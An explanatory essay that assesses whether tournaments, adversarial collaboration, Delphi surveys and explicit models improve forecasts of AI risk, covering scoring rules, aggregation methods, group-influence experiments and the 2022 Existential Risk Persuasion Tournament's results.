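# Do structured deliberation and explicit models improve forecasts about AI risk?

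## What is being compared, and how a forecast is judged

Forecasts about AI risk are estimates of how likely AI is to cause serious harm, how severe the harm would be and when systems capable of it will arrive. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, pointed out that debates over AI policy rest on such estimates even when nobody states them. Researchers have tried to improve on individual guesses with organised procedures such as tournaments, debates between opposed camps, anonymous surveys in several rounds and mathematical models.

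In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. For eight weeks they read, argued in writing and talked by video. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that their final median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Both groups used the same written definition of catastrophe, which was either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. A larger tournament in 2022 also ended with the two sides far apart. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), reports that four months of discussion moved neither side materially. The institute's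 *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the final medians for human extinction from any cause were 6% for experts and 1% for skilled generalists, and that AI was the topic that divided them most.

### Who forecasts, and by what method

Superforecasters are generalists who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a couple of years. Domain experts know the subject, such as AI, but don't need a forecasting record. The way organisers recruit experts affects whom their forecasts represent. In the 2023 project, staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded it, and members of the wider effective altruism community referred the worried experts, so their median does not represent AI researchers in general. Some studies also include members of the public, mainly for comparison.

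Language models now forecast too. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that the best models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of forecasting skill (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline comes from a single exercise in 2024. The company has a stake in the answer, but relying on a baseline that hasn't been updated is a real weakness.

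An elicitation format is the whole procedure for obtaining a forecast, including whom the organisers ask, how they word the questions, what discussion they arrange and what reward they offer. In a tournament, many people answer the same questions and compete, usually for prizes. Some tournaments add structured deliberation, in which people exchange reasons in set stages and may then revise their numbers. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to state and test their disagreement, often by looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast on the larger question. In a Delphi study, people answer a survey anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. In a repeated panel, organisers poll experts at intervals without asking them to debate. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes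 one such panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, as a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters.

An explicit model is a set of stated equations and inputs from which its author calculates a forecast. Models of risk often multiply conditional forecasts, each giving the probability of one event if another has happened. If a modeller puts a 50% chance on somebody building a dangerous system, a 20% chance on that system escaping control, and a 10% chance on catastrophe after an escape, the forecast is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. Models of AI timelines usually extend trends. One common input is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. Another is coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without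 it. The output may be a date for the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

### Accuracy, agreement and understanding

A method might make forecasts more accurate, bring forecasters closer to agreement, or show them why they disagree without changing their forecasts. Success at one of these is only weak evidence of success at the others.

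Suppose five people forecast whether AI systems will pass a certain test within a year, and events of this kind happen 60% of the time. Before talking, they say 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The most fluent speaker is a sceptic, and after an hour of discussion the forecasts are 25%, 25%, 30%, 30% and 35%. The range has shrunk from 60 points to 10, but the median has fallen from 40% to 30%, further from the true 60%. Measuring only agreement would therefore make the meeting look like a success even though the median forecast got worse.

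People's understanding can also improve without their forecasts changing. Rosenberg and colleagues found that in the 2023 project each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, although their forecasts barely converged. Scientists in other fields who have worked with their opponents describe something similar. Of those who answered the survey in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group had learned under what conditions each side's intuition held. These are people's own accounts of projects they had put a lot of work into, so they are weak evidence that understanding improved. But they do show why counting changed minds would miss part of the purpose of such projects.

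### Two ways to grade a probability

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability after the outcome is in. Write p for the stated probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happens and o = 0 if it does not. The two standard rules are:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Logarithmic score = ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − p) if it does not

A lower Brier score is better. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Logarithmic scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Conventions vary, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat both scores as rewards and add up the Brier terms for "yes" and "no", so their Brier score has the opposite sign and twice the size of the one above.

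As a worked case, take forecasts of 20% and 0.1% for the same disaster, roughly the positions of the two camps in 2023.

| Forecast | Brier, no disaster | Brier, disaster | Logarithmic, no disaster | Logarithmic, disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

If the disaster never comes, the lower forecast scores modestly better under both rules. If it does come, the Brier score separates the two by about 0.36 and the logarithmic score by about 5.3. The logarithmic penalty for misplaced confidence has no limit, so a forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity. The choice of rule can therefore determine which forecaster looks better. *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* compared many rules on forecasts of world events and found that the conclusions varied greatly between rules.

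Both standard rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating what she really believes. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows it. If she believes the probability is q and states p, she expects to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her forecast doesn't affect the last term, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. If q instead stands for the true chance, the same equation shows how much a mistaken belief worsens the expected score. In the invented meeting above, where q was 60%, the group's median had an expected Brier score of 0.28 before the discussion and 0.33 after it.

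Under this equation, large relative errors about rare events barely change the score. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true chance is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error adds an average of only 0.009², or 0.000081, per question to her Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an average Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model in an earlier round of ForecastBench. That difference of 0.020 is about 250 times larger than the forecaster's penalty, so a tenfold error about a catastrophe would be too small to distinguish from noise in an ordinary tournament.

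Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same set of situations. One remedy is a skill score, which measures improvement over a simple reference forecast, such as "nothing will change". For Brier scores, it is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference score, so 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than the reference forecast. Skill scores are generally not proper, though, and can reward a forecaster for reporting a probability that differs from what she believes.

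### Calibration and combining forecasts

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If 30 of 100 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated. So is one who gives 10% to 50 questions, of which 5 turn out "yes", and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 do. The second forecaster has a better average Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.21, because they can tell more likely events from less likely ones.

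Checking calibration takes many resolved forecasts at similar probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of the evidence on how to forecast concerns questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%, and that nobody yet knows how best to elicit very low probabilities.

Studies usually report an aggregate forecast rather than every individual's number. The aggregate is most often the median, the middle answer when the forecasts are put in order. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that taking the median in the 2022 tournament raised accuracy on the questions with known answers by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters.

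A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each forecast p to odds, p/(1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of all n odds, and converts the result r back to a probability, r/(1 + r). For forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 25%, the median is 1%, the ordinary average is 8.7% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.5%. If the lowest forecast were 0.001% instead, the median would stay at 1% and the average would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would give 0.3%.

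People disagree about whether an aggregate should react so strongly to one confident forecaster. It should if the low forecaster knows something the others do not. But *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average. A simple argument for it is that someone who has heard 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and thinks each equally likely to be right, should believe 5.5%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. In tests on resolved questions, the geometric mean of odds has tended to beat both the median and the average by small margins. For disasters there are no outcomes to test against, and the choice of aggregate can change the headline figure several-fold even if no forecaster changes their mind.

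### Which forecasts can be scored now

Some AI questions resolve soon. Researchers can use the rules above to grade a forecast of the top score on a named benchmark once the forecast's target date arrives. But even these outcomes arrive slowly, and when the Forecasting Research Institute published its first check on accuracy, it had outcomes for only 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament.

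Other questions ask when AI will reach a milestone. A full answer is a probability distribution over years, which is equivalent to a series of yes-or-no forecasts about whether the milestone will have been reached by 2030, by 2031, and so on. Once AI reaches the milestone, the continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery discuss, can be used to add up the Brier scores for the whole series. Until then, each passing year tests only the early part of the distribution, where a forecaster who expects the event decades from now has put little probability. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Scoring can't settle that difference this decade unless the event occurs.

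Forecasts of rare disasters by 2100 are even harder to judge. The deadline is more than seventy years away, and no one could score the forecasts after an extinction. If no disaster happened by 2100, the scores would reveal little about which forecast was better, since forecasts of 0.1% and 1% would earn logarithmic scores of −0.001 and −0.010. The event can happen only once, so there is no frequency to check the probability against.

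CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* doubts that a single probability is the right way to express a judgement about AI risk, because the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance rather than chance. Its example is a die that certainly has a star on one face and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and giving both figures shows how much is unknown. However, ordinary scoring rules need one number, and studies of AI risk have mostly asked for one.

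Researchers have looked for substitutes for the missing outcomes. One is the intersubjective forecast, a prediction of what other forecasters will say, which organisers can grade as soon as those forecasters have answered. It rewards people for knowing what others believe, which may be wrong. Another is to trust whoever did best on the short-run questions. This has not helped so far, because the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk in the 2022 tournament.

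### What counts as good evidence

To show that a method changed forecasts, a study needs either the same people's forecasts before and after it, or a comparison group that answered the same questions without it. Having both is much stronger than having either alone, because outside events can also change forecasts during the study. In the 2023 project, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% after the debate. Rosenberg and colleagues report that six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and that three of them gave as their reason the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three might have made the same change without the debate.

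A comparison group, ideally chosen at random, reveals this. Suppose a discussion group's average Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.17, while people who spend the same hours thinking alone improve from 0.20 to 0.18. Discussion then accounts for 0.01 of the improvement, and extra thought or fresh news for the other 0.02. An explicit model's forecasts likewise need to be compared with what similar people would have forecast without it, or with a simple extension of the trend. Accuracy can be judged only on questions that have resolved, whereas agreement can be measured from the forecasts alone.

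Few AI studies have either a before-and-after record or a comparison group. The 2023 project recorded forecasts before and after the debate, but all 22 participants took part in it, so there was no comparison group. Controlled comparisons are much easier to arrange with general-knowledge or geopolitical questions, because the answers are already known or arrive within months.

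## What experiments outside AI show about discussion and decomposition

Much of the case for deliberation rests on a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2013. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, sponsored it, and five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities. One group, the Good Judgment Project, produced the best forecasts in both years and ran randomised experiments on its forecasters.

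### Teams and training in a forecasting tournament

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results from 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could update their forecasts at any time and see their scores beside the leaders'.

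In the first year, the organisers randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to nine conditions. Some people worked alone, and others worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. The rest joined online teams of up to 25, where they could share news, forecasts and reasons. In each arrangement, some people had no training, some were trained to imagine scenarios, and some had about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. In the second year, the organisers kept only the individuals and teams with and without probability training, and added elite teams.

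The table gives average Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month. The scale runs from 0 to 2, so a score on a yes-or-no question is twice what the formula in the previous section gives.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1: alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Year 1: alone but saw others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
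| Year 1: team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 1: team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Year 2: alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2: team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2: team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Year 2: superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks of the first year, training alone improved the average score by 10%, teamwork alone by about 18%, and the two together by 25%. Seeing other people's forecasts without their reasons helped untrained forecasters only slightly. This suggests most of the benefit of teamwork came from exchanging news and arguments, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the extra instruction team members received in explaining forecasts and criticising one another constructively.

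Teams may have done better partly because someone on a team usually sees the latest news. In the first year, untrained teams led untrained individuals by only 0.02 in the first week and by 0.09 in the last. In the second year, though, the lead was 0.08 in the first week. The benefits of training and teamwork remained after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for when people first forecast and how often they updated.

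These scores are for individual forecasters, so they don't show that the median of a team beats the median of the same number of people working alone. That comparison matters when a study publishes one aggregate forecast. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, the project's final entry beat the simple average of the crowd, but it combined training, teams, prediction markets, elite teams and better aggregation formulas, so we can't credit the whole gain to discussion.

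The term "superforecaster" comes from the elite teams. The organisers took the 60 best performers of the first year and put them into five teams of 12. These teams had a large lead, but all 60 forecasters were put into them, so there was no equally good group working alone to compare them with. Some of the lead must come from the members' own skill, because *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers 743 participants in the tournament, reports that skill was surprisingly consistent over time. The elite teams also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

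### Delphi, meetings and markets against a plain average

A simple alternative to any group method is to ask people separately and average their answers. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested four methods on 227 students, randomly divided into 44 groups of mostly four to six people. Every group answered ten factual questions, each with a percentage as the answer. One question was what share of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given that the share was 4.1% in 1900.

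Eleven groups met and agreed on their answers. Eleven used the nominal group technique, in which people write estimates alone, discuss them, and then write final estimates alone. Eleven took part in a two-round Delphi survey by computer. The other eleven traded in a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the group's estimate.

The average error was 5.6 percentage points for Delphi, 5.9 for nominal groups, 7.1 for markets and 7.2 for meetings. With so few groups, these differences were not statistically significant. Only Delphi did significantly better than the average of its members' initial estimates, and part of that gain may have come from comparing a median (the Delphi result) with a mean (the benchmark). Students in the meetings gave no private estimates beforehand, so the experiment can't show whether a meeting beats averaging individual estimates.

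Older studies lean the same way but don't settle the matter. Graefe and Armstrong report that a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright found Delphi more accurate than unstructured discussion in five studies and less accurate in one. After Graefe and Armstrong excluded two papers that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, the count was three studies for Delphi and one against, with two ties. Even fewer studies compared Delphi with nominal groups. One favoured nominal groups and two found no difference. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* reports that markets did as well as Delphi in a field experiment on long-term forecasting problems.

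The small gains make sense because Graefe and Armstrong deliberately asked about facts on which no student was likely to have special knowledge, so the students had little to tell one another. They expect structured methods to do much better when each member knows something different, as when one person knows local rents and another knows traffic patterns. The tournament teams were in that position, because any member might come across a useful article. But members also have to share what they know, and Mellers and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which groups failed to bring out facts that only some members knew.

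People's impressions of a method are a poor guide to its accuracy. Graefe and Armstrong's students gave nominal groups the best ratings overall, while Delphi participants reported the most disagreement and the most confidence in their group's answers. In *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups*, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) argue that organisations use Delphi too little and that the reasoning it produces is an advantage over markets. They warn, however, that group pressure can lead to conformity in Delphi groups too.

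### When social influence helps or harms a crowd

Averaging people's estimates works because their errors partly cancel, which is less likely when people copy one another's errors. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how much copying it takes to weaken this effect. They put 144 students in Zurich into sessions of 12 and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders the authorities registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between attempts, students saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing, depending on the question.

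Seeing others' answers sharply narrowed the spread of the students' answers but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the range of answers, so someone who consulted the group would have been more likely to miss it, and it made the students more confident. This was a mild test of conformity, because the students had no discussion, no hierarchy and no reward for agreeing.

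This looks like a direct conflict with the tournament, but the two studies measured different things. For any set of numerical answers,

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of their answers

Discussion can make individual estimates much more accurate on average while making the group's mean estimate less accurate. Suppose 100 people attend a meeting, and four people guess the attendance as 60, 80, 100 and 140. The mean guess is 95, which has a squared error of 25, and the average individual squared error is 900. After discussion, they revise their guesses to 80, 85, 90 and 105. The average individual squared error falls to 187.5, but the mean guess is now 90, and its squared error has risen to 100.

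Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, found this pattern in a reanalysis of six experiments, including the one in Zurich. In 90% of 2,236 trials, the answers moved closer together. Individuals were more likely to improve or stay the same than to get worse, even when their group's mean got worse, and the most accurate quarter benefited about as often as everyone else. This is useful to someone who wants to improve her own forecast by talking to others, but less useful to someone who can already average everyone's separate answers, since telling each person to adopt the average would produce the same kind of gain.

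A group's mean answer improves only if its most influential members pull it in the right direction. In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran an experiment with online networks of 40 people. Participants saw the average answer of their contacts and could revise their own answer twice. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the error of the group's mean fell by about 10%. People whose first answers were accurate tended to revise them less, so the others moved towards them. When one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else, the result depended on that person's first answer.

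Some members tend to dominate a conversation even when everyone can speak. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) compared online chat with the exchange of numbers alone in 200 groups of 20 people. The group's mean became more accurate in 54% of the chats and 45% of the numerical exchanges. Neither figure clearly differed from chance, so the benefit Becker found for numerical exchange in 2017 did not reappear.

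Chat was more likely to improve a group's mean guess when most members started on the same side of that mean as the truth. For example, if the truth is 100 and the mean guess is 80, everyone who guessed more than 80 is on the true side. The mean improved in 69% of groups where most members started on the true side, and in only 40% of the others. Groups were also more likely to improve when their most talkative member started on the true side, but talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. Someone organising a discussion can't tell which side is the true one until they know the answer.

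Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, names the concentration of influence as the key network property for crowd accuracy. Concentration alone does not seem to be enough to explain accuracy, however. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of concentration depends on how the first answers are distributed.

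Confident people pull a group towards the truth only if they also tend to be more accurate. They often are on simple estimation tasks, but some questions tend to produce confident wrong answers. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports Delphi-like experiments in which the group's final accuracy depended strongly on how likely a question was to produce such answers. Most of the learning happened among people who had been willing to say they were undecided.

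Holding several separate discussions gives some protection against mistakes spreading among participants. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) describes experiments in which people debated general-knowledge questions face to face in small groups. Combining the agreed answers of a few groups gave better answers than averaging those of a large crowd. Members of a group can share what they know and correct each other, and keeping the groups separate prevents people from copying mistakes made in other groups. A study that puts all its participants into one discussion loses that protection.

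### Splitting a question into parts

Forecasters can also break a question down, estimate the parts and combine them. To work out how much milk a city's schools serve in a year, someone might multiply the number of pupils, the share who drink milk, the amount each drinks in a day and the number of school days. Suppose that each of the four estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5², or 2.25. (On a logarithmic scale, independent errors grow with the square root of the number of parts, and the square root of four is two.)

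Splitting the question helps only if a direct guess would have been less accurate. Someone with no idea how much milk schools serve might be wrong by a factor of ten, so splitting would help a lot, but a school caterer might be wrong by only a factor of two, and splitting would add error. If all four estimates are off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about five.

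Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong published experiments in 1994 that fit this arithmetic. Estimating a quantity's parts and multiplying them made people more accurate when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but often made them less accurate for other quantities.

Small biases can compound in models that multiply conditional forecasts. If the true probability of each of three steps is 50%, a forecaster who puts each at 40% gets 6.4% instead of 12.5%, although no single estimate looks unreasonable. A chain of steps also covers only one route to the event, so the forecaster has to add the probability of any other routes.

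The tournament offers indirect evidence on decomposition. Its scenario training taught people to use decision trees, which split the future into branches, as well as ways to imagine more possibilities and avoid incoherent probabilities. People who took this training were more accurate than people with no training, but less accurate than those who learned to start from past frequencies. Since the training taught several things, we can't tell what effect the trees had.

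### How far the results carry over to AI risk

Influence helped in the 2017 networks because more confident people tended to be more accurate. Tournament forecasters could also see their scores and learn whom to trust. People who forecast an AI catastrophe by 2100 get no such feedback, so there is little reason to expect the most confident of them to be the most accurate.

The main tool taught in probability training is also unusable when there are no similar past events to count. Even when there are, a good method can score badly if an unlikely outcome occurs. One tournament question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained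 teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One bad score has little effect on an average over 199 questions, but there is no comparable set of questions over which to average a forecast of human extinction.

The participants differ too. Most of the laboratory subjects were students or anonymous online workers with no stake in the answer and no history with one another. Graefe and Armstrong expect group pressure to be stronger in real organisations, where some members outrank others. People who have argued about AI risk for years may have heard most of each other's reasons already, in which case discussion would give them as little new information as it gave the subjects who answered almanac questions.

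The benefits of teamwork should carry over best to AI questions that resemble the tournament's, such as the top score on a benchmark next spring, because participants can bring different knowledge and soon find out who was right. For catastrophes later this century, the experiments support collecting private forecasts before any discussion and keeping some groups separate, but they don't show how much discussion would improve accuracy.

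## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. It collected private forecasts before any discussion and kept some groups separate until late in the tournament, a design the laboratory results support. Earlier that year, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for the long-run outcomes are hard to find.

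The new tournament therefore added persuasion. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments had identified the superforecasters, led the research team. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, told applicants that teams would write explanations meant to change other people's minds in the right direction.

### Stages and rewards

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The full report lists the experts by field: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. A later post by the Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts. About 500 people had applied, and analysts chose the experts based on their publications and work histories.

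In the first stage, everyone forecast alone. In the second, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams, with each expert team drawing on all the fields. The organisers then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, so the two groups argued with each other for the first time. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

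All participants had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris how the tournament rewarded participants. For the short-run questions, the institute set money aside to be paid out in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For persuasion, teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. These votes measure persuasion imperfectly, since people may find an argument useful because they already agree with it. The questions about 2100 needed a third kind of reward, described below.

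### The estimates for 2100

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, which would be about 800 million people today. It defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. Neither definition covers a future in which AI permanently takes control but most people survive, so participants who feared that outcome most could not express that fear in these forecasts.

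The table gives the final medians. The expert column gives the median for all experts in the first two rows and for specialists in the subject in the others.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
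| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, with a 4% chance. They also thought the danger from AI was far off. They estimated that by 2030 there was a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI. The institute also asked several hundred members of the public about extinction. Their median forecasts, 2% for AI and 5% for any cause, fell between those of the two groups.

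Karger was interested in the agreement on natural causes because it counts against the idea that experts overstate every small risk. But it's fairly weak evidence, because asteroid strikes, unlike AI, have a long record, and two groups that look up the same record will give similar answers even if one tends to overstate small risks.

The two groups also agreed fairly well about what AI would be able to do. The experts predicted that an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, would exist in 2046, and the superforecasters predicted 2060. For an AI system that has written three New York Times bestsellers, their predictions were 2038 and 2050. But they disagreed about the consequences of AI. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

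A survey at the end of the tournament supports the same conclusion. In it, superforecasters assumed that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or would transform the economy as profoundly. On that assumption, their median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The starting figure differs from the 0.38% above because the survey was a separate exercise.) This was still well below the 3% that the AI experts gave without any such assumption, so different timelines can explain some of the gap but not most of it.

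Medians also don't show how widely individuals differed. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, analysed 163 forecasts of AI extinction and expressed them as yearly risks. Converted to total risk by 2100, his figures are about one in a million at the 5th percentile and about 37% at the 95th. He left out seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters, reasoning that nobody can be infinitely certain. Grilo supposes that these people meant "astronomically low", which is probably right, but the zeros suggest that some skilled forecasters were not choosing carefully among very small numbers.

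Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Karger's hopeful interpretation of the tournament is that people whose probability estimates differ tenfold may still support many of the same policies. The answers fit that interpretation, but they show only how each group would divide a fixed amount, not how much it would give up to reduce the risk from AI.

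### How far the forecasts moved

Before any discussion, the superforecasters' median forecast for the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.5%, and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%, so the superforecasters had moved slightly further from the experts' initial median.

Whether the groups converged depends on how one measures the gap between their forecasts. In percentage points, it shrank by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. The percentage-point gap is easy to misread when all the forecasts are falling. If both groups had halved their estimates, that gap would have halved too, but the experts' estimate would still have been 12 times as high. The ratio matters more to someone who decides how much prevention is worth by multiplying the probability of a disaster by its cost. On a logarithmic scale,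 the gap closed by only about a sixth.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that forecasts for 2050, and for extinction from any cause, also came somewhat closer together. The change in the AI forecasts is statistically significant by the usual test only if one treats the forecasts as independent. Teammates had been reading one another's arguments for months, so the forecasts weren't independent, and Karger put little weight on the result.

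Dropouts make the drop in the experts' median forecast even harder to interpret. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If five experts forecast 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two with the highest forecasts leave, the median falls to 3% without anyone changing their mind. These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, but departures alone could produce a drop as large as the one in the tournament. The group of AI experts was also small. If they left at the same rate as the other experts, about 16 of the original 32 remained.

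Karger accepted that dropouts were a big problem for measuring changes of belief. He was less worried about the final estimates, because people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and he thought those who left would not have changed theirs much either. His claim about those who left is a guess, since they were no longer there to be asked.

The experts who did lower their forecasts may also have been responding to the news. Karger mentioned growing attention to AI safety during those months as a possible cause, and without a comparison group the organisers couldn't separate its effect from that of the debate. They couldn't measure how forecasts changed on the short-run questions, because too few people had given both an early and a late forecast. Karger called this a flaw in the project.

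Karger and colleagues concluded in their journal article that neither side materially moved the other. The superforecasters clearly didn't move much, but the data for the experts are consistent with either a real but modest change or none.

### Rewarding answers about 2100

A prize payable in 2100 would not motivate participants, so the organisers used intersubjective forecasts for the long-run questions. Each participant gave a personal estimate, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say and a prediction of what the experts would say. Participants earned more the closer their two predictions came to the groups' answers, which they couldn't see. The headline estimates above are the personal ones, which earned nothing.

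This kind of reward, which the institute calls reciprocal scoring, is meant to encourage honest thought about the question itself. If the target group is trying to work out the truth, a good way to predict its answer is to do the same. How well this works depends largely on the target. Karger pointed out that someone predicting a random New Yorker's view on a difficult question might just say 50%.

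He and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, with questions that would soon resolve. A third forecast without reward, a third earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, and a third earned money for predicting what a group of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. This is good evidence that the method works on questions where superforecasters are known to be accurate, but nobody knows whether they are accurate about the risk of extinction by 2100.

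In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of superforecasters at this task gave a median estimate of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The best fifth of experts also gave much lower estimates than other experts, often about a tenth as high.

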